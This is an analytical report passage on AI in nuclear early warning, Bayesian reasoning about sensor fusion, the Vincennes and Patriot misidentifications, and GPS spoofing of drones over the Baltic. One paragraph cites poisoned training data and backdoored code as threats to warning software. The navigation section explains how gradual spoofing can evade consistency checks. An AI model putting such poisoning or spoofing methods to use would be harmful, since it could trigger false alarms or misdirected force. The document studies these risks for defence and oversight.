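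Fusion has real advantages. It reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, and it keeps working if one fails. Its drawback is that a very confident reading from one sensor can outweigh the silence of another, as an extension of the invented sensors used earlier shows. Let the chance of attack in a crisis be 1 in 10,000. A learned classifier examines a satellite signal and rates it a billion times more likely in an attack than in a quiet period. The radar, which should by now have the missile in view and would detect 99.9% of attacks, shows nothing, which divides the odds by about 1,000. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

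odds of attack ≈ (1 / 10,000) × 1,000,000,000 × (1 / 1,000) = 100 to 1

The fused display would show a 99% chance of attack. Dual phenomenology would not produce a confirmed warning, because it requires both sensors to indicate an attack. If the classifier was overconfident and the signal was only 10,000 times more likely in an attack than without one, the correct probability of attack is about 0.1%. An officer who sees only the 99% cannot detect the error.

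### How strong the inference is

Richter and Tom write in their summary that China's posture "likely lacks" dual phenomenology. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that this is difficult to assess with high confidence and that China does not seem to be prioritizing robust requirements of this kind. The more cautious claim is much easier to defend.

If published journals don't mention a secret launch rule, that is only weak evidence that China doesn't have one. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is initially a 50% chance that China has no such rule. Suppose also that the chance of finding no mention of a rule in the journals is 70% if China has one and 95% if it doesn't. Finding no mention then raises the chance that there is no rule to only about 58%. Chinese officers would be unlikely to discuss launch procedures freely in engineering journals, and researchers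 who study infrared noise would naturally propose better filters whatever the launch rule was.

China and the United States are both interested in data fusion. Long recommends that American warning systems combine infrared and radar data with records of earlier launches, and the Defense Innovation Unit wants fusion in its new software. Richter and Tom accept that the United States still requires two sources, and they acknowledge that fusion alone does not prove that such a rule is missing. A command post can run a fused estimate and also show each sensor's readings separately. The American solicitation asks for data provenance, a record of where each item came from, which would at least make it possible to compare the fused estimate with the separate readings.

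Most of the Chinese technical studies that Richter and Tom cite date from 2015 to 2022, so they may be poor evidence of how officers use the newer radars and satellites. The story about the Rocket Force academy is more recent and more worrying, but the security measures could have been passwords or encryption rather than checks on a warning. However, in 2021 a writer in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation, and Richter and Tom themselves think automated retaliation unlikely.

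They would change their minds if they saw evidence that fused results serve only as advice to officers, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or more discussion among political leaders of false alarms. They find few of these signs at present. On this evidence, China probably puts speed first and hopes that software will control the false alarms, but whether its officers must wait for a second sensor remains unknown.

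### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Chinese and American hopes for AI in early warning depend on whether a program can learn to recognise an attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train on. Long is more optimistic, saying there is often extensive historical data. These views partly concern different tasks. States have watched many missile tests, so a program can learn to recognise the heat of a particular rocket motor. But it has no examples of a large nuclear attack, of the jamming and explosions that might come with one, or of the difference between a test and an attack in the minutes when both look the same. Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that the program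 may lack.

Developers fill the gap with simulated attacks and with proxies such as test launches, which limits what testing can prove. To be 95% confident that a program misses fewer than 1 attack in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent simulated attacks with no misses. Even then, the result would show only that the program detects what the simulator produces. If the simulator's designers have misjudged how an enemy would attack, the program and its test will contain the same mistake. Simulation is weaker still for the whole chain from sensor to president. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* judges that no current model captures the whole chain during a real crisis.

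False alarms are easier to measure because quiet periods are plentiful. But showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 quiet periods produce a false alarm takes about 30,000 such periods without one, or nearly three and a half years if each lasts an hour. If the developers retrain the program after two years, the earlier record no longer fully applies to it.

An event that resembles nothing in the training data causes a different kind of error. Many classifiers divide 100% among the categories they were trained on. If those are "missile", "aircraft" and "sunlight", the scores for an exploding gas pipeline must still add up to 100%, and most of that may go to "missile" only because the other categories fit worse. Designers can add a category for unknown objects or a test for unfamiliar inputs, but they must decide in advance what counts as unfamiliar. Participants at the think tank's February 2026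 meeting of more than 60 specialists called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. Correctly classifying a thousand ordinary launches is therefore weak evidence that a model will classify an unusual one correctly.

An adversary might also cause the error on purpose, by feeding the sensors false signals or corrupting the program. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes poisoned training data and code altered to include a backdoor. Su and colleagues add that corrupted data is hard to notice because these programs are opaque. An enemy planning a real attack would presumably want the system to miss it. It could also cause false alarms until officers stopped believing the system, and a third party might interfere because it wanted two nuclear powers to fight. Combining data from many sources does not necessarily help. Jack Shanahan,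 a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that doing so "may create false confidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

### Predicting a launch before it happens

"Left of launch" means acting against a missile before it flies, a reference to timelines that run from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's public use to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. Such action can include cyber attacks, sabotage, or air and missile strikes on launchers. All of these require knowing where the missiles are, and a pre-emptive strike also requires believing that the enemy is about to use them. AI could help by searching satellite images, communications and other data for signs of preparation, such as launchers leaving their bases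 or submarines going to sea.

The main American example in the article is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for strategic decision-making software. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. This accuracy rate doesn't measure how well the software would predict a nuclear attack. A program that predicted "no nuclear attack today" every day since 1945 would have been wrong only twice, but it would have been useless as a warning. Judging Rhombus's software as a warning tool would require knowing how often it predicted a rare, dangerous event and how often that event then occurred. The journalist infers from contracts, documents and commanders' statements that such tools are now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Rhombus also gives a favourable account of its software, saying it identified activity at Pakistani bases that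 others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation.

Signs of preparation are ambiguous even when the sensors are perfect. Suppose mobile launchers leave their bases in 90% of the weeks before an attack and in 5% of all other weeks, and that during a crisis 1 week in 1,000 leads to an attack. Of the crisis weeks in which launchers leave their bases, less than 2% are then followed by an attack. But a government that fears being attacked will also disperse its launchers to protect them, which makes the sign less informative during a crisis, when leaders most want it. If the government does so in half of the crisis weeks without an attack, the share followed by an attack falls to about 0.2%.

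A second kind of sensor offers little protection against a mistaken prediction of an attack. Radar can show that a missile reported by a satellite does not exist, but no sensor can show that a government does not intend to launch next week, and the government may not have decided. A false missile warning is exposed when nothing lands, but a state that strikes the launchers first because of a prediction may never learn whether the prediction was right.

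The threshold for a pre-emptive strike should be high. In the formula, F is the harm done by striking on a false prediction, and M is only the damage that striking first would avert if the prediction were true. If a false strike would start a full nuclear war, and a justified one would avert a third of the damage of such a war, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. Launcher movements in the example could not support a probability anywhere near that. A much lower probability could justify less drastic steps, such as a telephone call or moving one's own bombers, although the other side may see the bomber movements as preparation for an attack.

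Fear of such a strike can be dangerous even if nobody plans one. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarised by Saalman, says American efforts to find and track mobile launchers worry China and Russia by threatening their ability to retaliate. The report warns that leaders would have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. Su and colleagues likewise argue that a state can move towards launch on warning if it doubts that enough of its weapons would survive. Better prediction on one side could therefore give the other a reason to rely on faster and less certain warnings.

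Prediction can also be used in missile warning itself. Long suggests adding intelligence on an enemy's readiness and submarine patrols to the assessment of a possible attack. This makes statistical sense because it updates the base rate. But a higher base rate alone was enough to change the hypothetical sensor's alarm from almost certainly false to equally likely to be true or false. A program that mistakes a military exercise for preparation for an attack could raise the base rate that much by itself, and the officer would see only the resulting higher probability of attack.

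### Whether saved time becomes thinking time

Supporters of AI in early warning claim that it would distinguish attacks from false alarms better and give leaders more time. The first claim is plausible for narrow tasks. A program that compares an infrared signal with thousands of earlier launches may well do better than fixed rules. Agahi adds that AI could spot odd readings from a faulty sensor, though software that does this would not necessarily have caught the American data-handling faults of 1979 and 1980. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk of one from the existing semi-automated assessment. He gives no figures, and his comparison is most convincing where officers can still inspect each sensor separately.

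Displaying data faster would add little warning time. The Defense Innovation Unit will accept a delay of five seconds between data arriving and appearing on a screen, and would prefer two. The difference is less than 0.2% of a 30-minute missile flight. In November 1979 officers dismissed the false attack warning in under six minutes, and they presumably spent much of that time comparing reports and talking to one another. AI may save minutes where analysts now have to search through large amounts of data, but the larger gains in warning time come from predicting an attack before launch, which is the least reliable use of AI in early warning.

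Leaders may not use the time saved by faster analysis to deliberate. A state that already plans to launch on warning does gain time. But if a state previously could not react before impact, fast warning gives its leaders a new choice, which they may have to make within minutes. China may be in this position as its new sensors come into service. Planners can also cite faster computers as a reason to remove a slow human check.

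At the February 2026 meeting, one speaker argued that delay can prevent escalation because it leaves room for diplomacy and restraint. Correll has warned that adversaries' use of AI may speed up targeting and shorten the time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. If each side expects the other to act faster, both have a reason to use the time AI saves to respond sooner. Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much once people have to rely on AI just to keep up. The United States and China have both affirmed that humans should decide on nuclear use, but neither has said how much time those humans should have or what they must be able to check.

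### Fail-safe reviews and a graded risk framework

Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that people make the central judgements and that testing can validate the technology. She thinks AI may undermine all these assumptions. A new review would have to establish where AI is already in use, including in intelligence and cyber tools not classed as nuclear, and how its errors could reach a decision maker.

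A 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists makes more detailed proposals for the United States and grades AI by the job it does. Participants saw fairly little danger in weapons research, and Long says the same of maintenance and logistics, while decision support could present extreme risks. The risk in early warning is less clear. Participants thought that using AI to combine data from warning sites could make an accidental error more likely, whereas Long considers the added risk modest. The report also recommends barriers against "function creep", so that a tool approved for sorting images cannot become part of a launch decision without new tests and approval. Such a barrier would apply if the Pentagon moved its missile-defence software into nuclear warning.

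Under the think tank's memo, US Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and two defence policy offices would write a common testing framework. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. Testers would measure how often a generative system confabulates, using realistic and, if necessary, secret data. They would have operators use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether the operators defer to it too readily. They would also attack the system with known techniques and watch how the software and its users respond. The 2026 report adds false alarms and changes in performance over time to the list of things to test.

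These tests would measure some things that accuracy scores cannot. Testers could, for example, give crews a fused warning at 99% while the radar shows nothing, and count how many notice the discrepancy. They could repeat this hundreds of times without a real attack. But they could not learn how the same crews would behave if they believed millions of people were about to die. An outside reviewer would also need access to some of a state's most secret systems.

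The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* therefore calls for regular official reports on AI tools in nuclear operations, independent audits, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Moving away from prompt retaliation, which resembles what Odom wanted in 1980, would require sustained talks among the nuclear powers, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026.

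## Air-defence errors: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews track real aircraft every day and may have only a minute to decide whether one is attacking them. Two of their best-documented failures had opposite causes. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers held accurate data on the airliner, but the crew told the captain something different. In Iraq in 2003, computers in the US Army's Patriot missile batteries classified two friendly jets as missiles. The crews accepted the classifications, and three airmen died.

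### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Aegis is the Navy's system of radar, computers, displays and missiles for defending ships against air attack. Its tapes recorded the airliner's track and most of the buttons the crew pressed, but not those at the consoles of the captain and his two main advisers, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. The table draws on their report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It uses Iranian time and nautical miles.

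| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet; transponder code Mode III 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing; same code | The identification supervisor announces a military code, Mode II 1100, and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells its commander in Bahrain that an F-14 is approaching; one officer says it may be a commercial aircraft |
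| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire; warnings continue |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, over 11,000 feet, climbing | Near the end of this minute, an operator begins to call out a falling altitude |
| 10:24:05 | 12 miles, about 12,400 feet, climbing at 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | Missile hits at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The ship later reports a target at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots |

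The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were firing at Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had also recently moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, the shared civil and military airfield from which Flight 655 departed. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of Flight 655 as a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire.

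The F-14 identification probably came from a genuine signal sent by a different aircraft. A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, while Mode II is military. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left the airfield, but his separate transponder display did not follow it because he had to move its range setting by hand. For almost 90 seconds, the display remained set to receive replies from around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II code. The main Aegis computer never attached that code to the airliner. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again and got only Mode III, but "F-14" soon appeared on the large screen.

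The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort or reject data that do not fit. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14, and used every gap on the voice circuit to warn about it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading the altitude off his screen. The investigators also considered simpler mistakes possible. The coordinator may have called out the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for the altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

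A mix-up of track numbers is another possibility. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474 and then changed it to 4131. A British ship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes opened that record for five seconds. It showed a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the Vincennes later reported for the airliner. Investigators ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Someone could still have looked up the airliner's old number, although the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

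Three other people on the ship supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently. Several people repeating one voice report add little confirmation, just as the command posts that saw the same test attack in November 1979 added little. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the post that would normally have checked such reports.

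The errors then entered the official account. Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving at over 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Investigators traced that figure to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling past that height.

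### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Aegis accurately measured the aircraft's position, height and speed and recorded the right transponder code, but these data did not classify the aircraft. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, drawing on early leaks, reported that the sailors had misread the radar data, which is mostly right. A common version of the story goes too far in claiming that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew ignored it.

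The identity stored in the computer was wrong from the first minute. An operator entered "unknown assumed enemy" because a standing order required that label for every track that began in Iran. Another operator later tagged the track as an F-14. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but any aircraft could send such a code, and Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used civil codes and routes.

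The display also made the wrong label easier to see than the correct altitude. The large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position and identity but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, so someone had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Fogarty thought the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the computer alone, and Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft would still have counted as a possible enemy.

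Crist's view seems more convincing, because most of the other signs fitted an airliner about as well as an attacker. The Vincennes was a mile from the centre of the air corridor, so an ordinary flight would have come almost straight at it. The pilot did not answer warnings, but he was probably too busy with take-off and air-traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant; some addressed an "Iranian F-14". By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under both explanations should not change the estimate. A dive towards the ship would have been much more likely from an attacker, so the false report of a dive probably carried more weight than any of the true reports.

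The base rate did not favour an F-14 either. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there in the previous week. The crew's recent experience may have suggested the opposite, since US ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month and only two of those challenges were to commercial aircraft.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. The ship's operators saw it climb, at least one of them took it for a civilian flight, and the captain judged it no threat. That judgement was easier for him because the airliner was not heading for his ship.

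### How Patriot took aircraft for missiles

Patriot combines a ground radar, computers and interceptor missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was used to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. At 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March 2003, a US battery shot down a British Tornado GR4A that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery.

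The Patriot computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply from an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet beginning its descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

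A reply in Mode 4, an encrypted code, would have prevented the classification. But the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning, and the board found no firm evidence that it had responded at any point in the mission. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although having the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled every mode.

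A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it already had in many training exercises.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board called them fully trained, but a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

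The British summary says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was poorly connected to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it had to use a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew launched the missile themselves. The SpaceNews report that Patriot had too much autonomy refers to the automation criticised by the Defense Science Board, which describes a "largely automatic" operating protocol and crews who had learned to trust the software. Having a human in the loop did not protect against error because the crew had little except the computer's classification to go on.

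US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list of eight contributory factors is a fuller explanation, because a failed transponder would have mattered much less with tighter criteria or a working link to headquarters.

The second shootdown is less well documented. On 2 April 2003 a Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (CBS News, *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*). Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) notes that the military took more than 20 months to release its summary.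 The summary did not explain the misidentification. If the two batteries' computers applied similar rules to similar radar data, their agreement that the jet was a missile added little confirmation.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, asked whether chronic faults in Patriot had contributed to White's death. In an account reposted by the AI Incident Database, Riggs recalls screens that showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles, and others that showed missiles where there was nothing. The system sometimes corrected itself. Once, he says, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" This is one reporter's recollection and does not establish what happened to White, but it suggests that Patriot made other misclassifications besides the two shootdowns.

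Misidentification also happened in reverse, when a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Patriot did well against actual ballistic missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

### Where someone could have stepped in

On the Vincennes there were chances to correct the error at almost every step.

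- **Before the flight:** Commanders could have chosen a neutral label for tracks from Iran. They needed to know how much civil traffic there was. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July.
- **10:17 to 10:20:** The identification supervisor could have moved his transponder display's range setting onto the aircraft, if he had realised that it was still on the airfield. He did check the flight schedule, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.
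- **10:21:** The captain acknowledged the suggestion of a commercial aircraft by raising his hand. To press the point, the officer needed evidence, such as the second transponder query that had returned only Mode III. The commander in Bahrain approved the engagement, subject to a warning, but had no usable live data with which to check the identification.
- **10:21 to 10:23:** Officers on the Sides could have objected by radio. Some of the crew knew that the Vincennes was preparing to fire, and an operator remembered reporting a civilian flight to the officer in charge of the watch. That officer did not remember hearing it.
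- **10:23 to 10:24:** The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the readout in front of him. He needed to know that the spoken reports might not have come from the data, and he had only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.
- **After 10:24:05:** Another operator still had to press a button to authorise firing, and did so 14 seconds after the captain turned his key. But he too believed that the aircraft was descending.

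Most of the chances to prevent the Tornado's loss came well before the last minute. The people who set the classification criteria needed a list of the missiles Iraq actually had. A transponder check with a controller after take-off would probably have revealed the fault to the aircrew, who could then have followed the procedures for flying without IFF. Planners could have routed returning jets to account for the Patriot batteries' positions and arcs of fire.

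In the final minute, the Patriot crew needed to know that a friendly jet was returning along that path. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognise the jet. The crew could also have held fire to see whether the track changed, but they needed to know how long they could safely wait if it was a missile. Too little information about the Hornet is public to trace its last minutes in the same way.

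### Trusting or questioning the display

The altitude readouts on the Vincennes correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, and the crew would have known this if they had trusted them. Patriot crews had learned to trust their display, and this contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. Teaching crews to question the display might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the crew of the Vincennes another reason to believe a colleague's confident but wrong report over a correct readout.

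How much a crew should trust a missile label also depends on the base rate of missiles. During the invasion, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the computers had labelled 1 in 1,000 of those sorties as a missile, along with all nine real ones. Only nine of the 50 labels, or 18%, would have been right. A crew that fired at every label would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft, and one that ignored every label would let nine missiles through. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of sorties, about 96% of the labels would be right, and a crew that ignored them would let 900 missiles through. The Defense Science Board similarly says that Patriot's automatic design suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions of 2003.

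Part of the conflict goes away if crews trust measurements more than labels. The labels "assumed enemy", "F-14" and "anti-radiation missile" were all wrong, while the altitude measured on the Vincennes was right. But this rule has limits. The Mode II code was probably a genuine measurement attached to the wrong aircraft, and some of the missiles Riggs describes did not exist. A crew with one minute may also not have time to check the data behind a label. Experiments can measure how often people trust such output too much or too little, but we can't tell from either accident how common these errors are.

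### What changed afterwards

After Flight 655, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a transponder display that would follow the selected aircraft. He also suggested exercises with some target drones flying like airliners. Crist promised to correct the order to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Nobody in the Navy faced disciplinary action, and the Department of Defense had an administrative censure withdrawn.

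For Patriot, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode 4 and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. British commanders recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and the Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire, so giving operators more control is worthwhile only if they also get better information.

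Evidence that a repair worked has to come from the conditions in which the failure occurred. In 2005 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that Patriot had shown it could intercept several ballistic missiles at once. That result is little evidence of whether it would avoid firing on a friendly jet. The office said that testing a whole battalion required simulators that presented realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft.

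Evidence from real operations would take far too long to gather. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that would require roughly 615,000 comparable sorties without a shootdown, 15 times as many as in the invasion. A simulator could present that many flights much sooner, but it would have to include the conditions in which the Tornado was lost, such as silent transponders, missing codes and broken links to headquarters.

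## Autonomous navigation: drones and vessels that go where they should not

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries knew where they were but misjudged what was coming towards them. An uncrewed vehicle can also miscalculate its own position. If it then strays across a border, people on the other side have to decide whether it is lost or attacking.

### How an uncrewed vehicle finds its position

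Most uncrewed vehicles rely on satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites to solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The calculated position is usually accurate to within a few metres. But the signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out, and they hardly penetrate sea water.

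Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. Small errors add up too. Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, and nothing corrects it. After ten minutes (600 seconds) the position error is

½at² = ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres

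After one minute the error is only 18 metres. By the tenth minute the estimated speed is wrong by 6 m/s, so even if the sensor then worked perfectly, the position error would keep growing by 360 metres a minute. Better sensors drift much less, but the makers of a cheap one-way drone may not want to pay more for them.

A vehicle can correct this drift by matching what it senses to a map. It can compare a camera image of the ground with stored pictures, a radar image with a chart of the coast, or a sonar image with a map of the seabed. This works well over distinctive terrain, but open water has few landmarks, snow or cloud can hide them, and one field may look so much like another that the computer finds a good match in the wrong place.

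Navigation computers usually combine these estimates, giving more weight to the ones with smaller expected errors. A standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error. If a satellite fix is typically 5 metres off and the inertial estimate 1,800 metres off, the satellite fix gets about 130,000 times the weight. This weighting is sensible as long as the satellite signals are genuine.

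### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming overwhelms the receiver with noise until it can't fix a position. Spoofing sends a stronger, counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts, so the computer calculates a false position. A jammed vehicle falls back on its other sensors, and its computer can at least detect that the uncertainty is growing, but a spoofed vehicle may show no sign of trouble. In the example above, if a spoofer shifts the satellite fix by 20 km, the fused position shifts by only 15 centimetres less.

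Designers can make the computer reject any satellite fix that differs from the inertial estimate by more than, say, three times the inertial error, or 5.4 km. This check would catch a sudden jump of 20 km, but it may miss a false position that drifts by 2 metres every second, because each accepted fix also resets the inertial estimate. After an hour, the vehicle could be 7.2 km from where its computer puts it. An attacker can also jam first and spoof later, when the inertial error has grown and the check has to be looser.

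### From a wrong position to the use of force

Autonomous navigation can lead to the use of force in three ways. A country may mistake a stray vehicle for an attacker. A vehicle's software may classify an obstacle or another craft as hostile. Or two autonomous systems may escalate, each responding to the other's defensive moves until one of them fires.

Only incidents of vehicles straying off course are well documented in public. There seems to be no documented case of a naval drone firing because its software mistook a harmless craft for an enemy, but a position error could quite easily cause such an incident. Suppose an armed patrol boat flags every unlisted ship inside its country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles (about 22.2 km) from the coast. The boat is 20 km out, and its radar correctly shows a cargo ship 3 km farther out, in international waters. If the boat's calculated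 position has drifted 1.8 km towards the shore, its computer places the cargo ship 21.2 km from the coast and flags it as an intruder. Every other ship on the display shifts by the same distance in the same direction, so comparing their positions would not reveal the error.

### Drones that cross a border

Ukraine attacks Russian oil terminals near St Petersburg with long-range drones that fly close to the Baltic states, and Russia interferes with satellite navigation to stop them. Many of these drones have ended up in NATO countries. The table draws on Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026), Mint's *NATO Jet Downs Drone as Concerns Grow Over Russia Threat* and Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026). Some details that officials gave the press come from *Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies*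 (2026), published by Blaze Media, a partisan outlet.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Estonia, Latvia, Finland | One drone hit Estonia's Auvere power station; others crashed | Strays from Ukrainian attacks on Russia; Ukraine told Finland that Russian interference was likely |
| 7 May | Latvia | A drone exploded at an oil depot and damaged four tanks | Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare |
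| 19 May | Estonia | A Romanian F-16 shot a drone down | Most likely Ukrainian and diverted by jamming, according to Estonia |
| 20 May | Lithuania | Vilnius took shelter and closed its airport | Russian interference |
| 29 May | Galați, Romania | A Russian drone hit an apartment block and wounded two people | No guidance failure reported |
| 14 August | Latvia | An Italian Eurofighter shot a drone down | Russian electronic warfare, according to Latvia |
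| 27 November | Latvia, Estonia | Jets took off; Latvia also sent an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying the intruder | Unknown |

*French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) describes a similar shootdown in June, and *NATO fighter jet shoots down drone in Romania near border with Ukraine* (CBS News) describes one in August. None of these reports identifies AI as a cause. Those that give a technical cause cite interference with ordinary satellite guidance. According to Mint, a drone that loses its signal drifts with the wind or follows a default path.

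Russian interference with satellite navigation is better established than the cause of any single stray flight. In May 2026 Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic coast, up from three at the start of 2025, with a range of up to 450 km. Defense News reports that researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced interference to two coastal sites there. It is therefore hard to doubt that Russia interferes, but much less clear whether it deliberately steers drones into its neighbours. Lithuania and Ukraine say it does, and Russia denies it. Transmitters that protect an oil terminal would scatter drones in many directions even if nobody wanted them to land in Estonia. Sending a drone to a chosen place is possible but harder than throwing it off course, because the operator would need to know roughly where it was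 and what route it was following.

Latvia's defence ministry blamed Russian electronic warfare for the August intrusion before saying whose drone it was, and a senior official said that nobody had found the wreck. This was a reasonable guess, but it rested mostly on how often electronic warfare had caused earlier intrusions.

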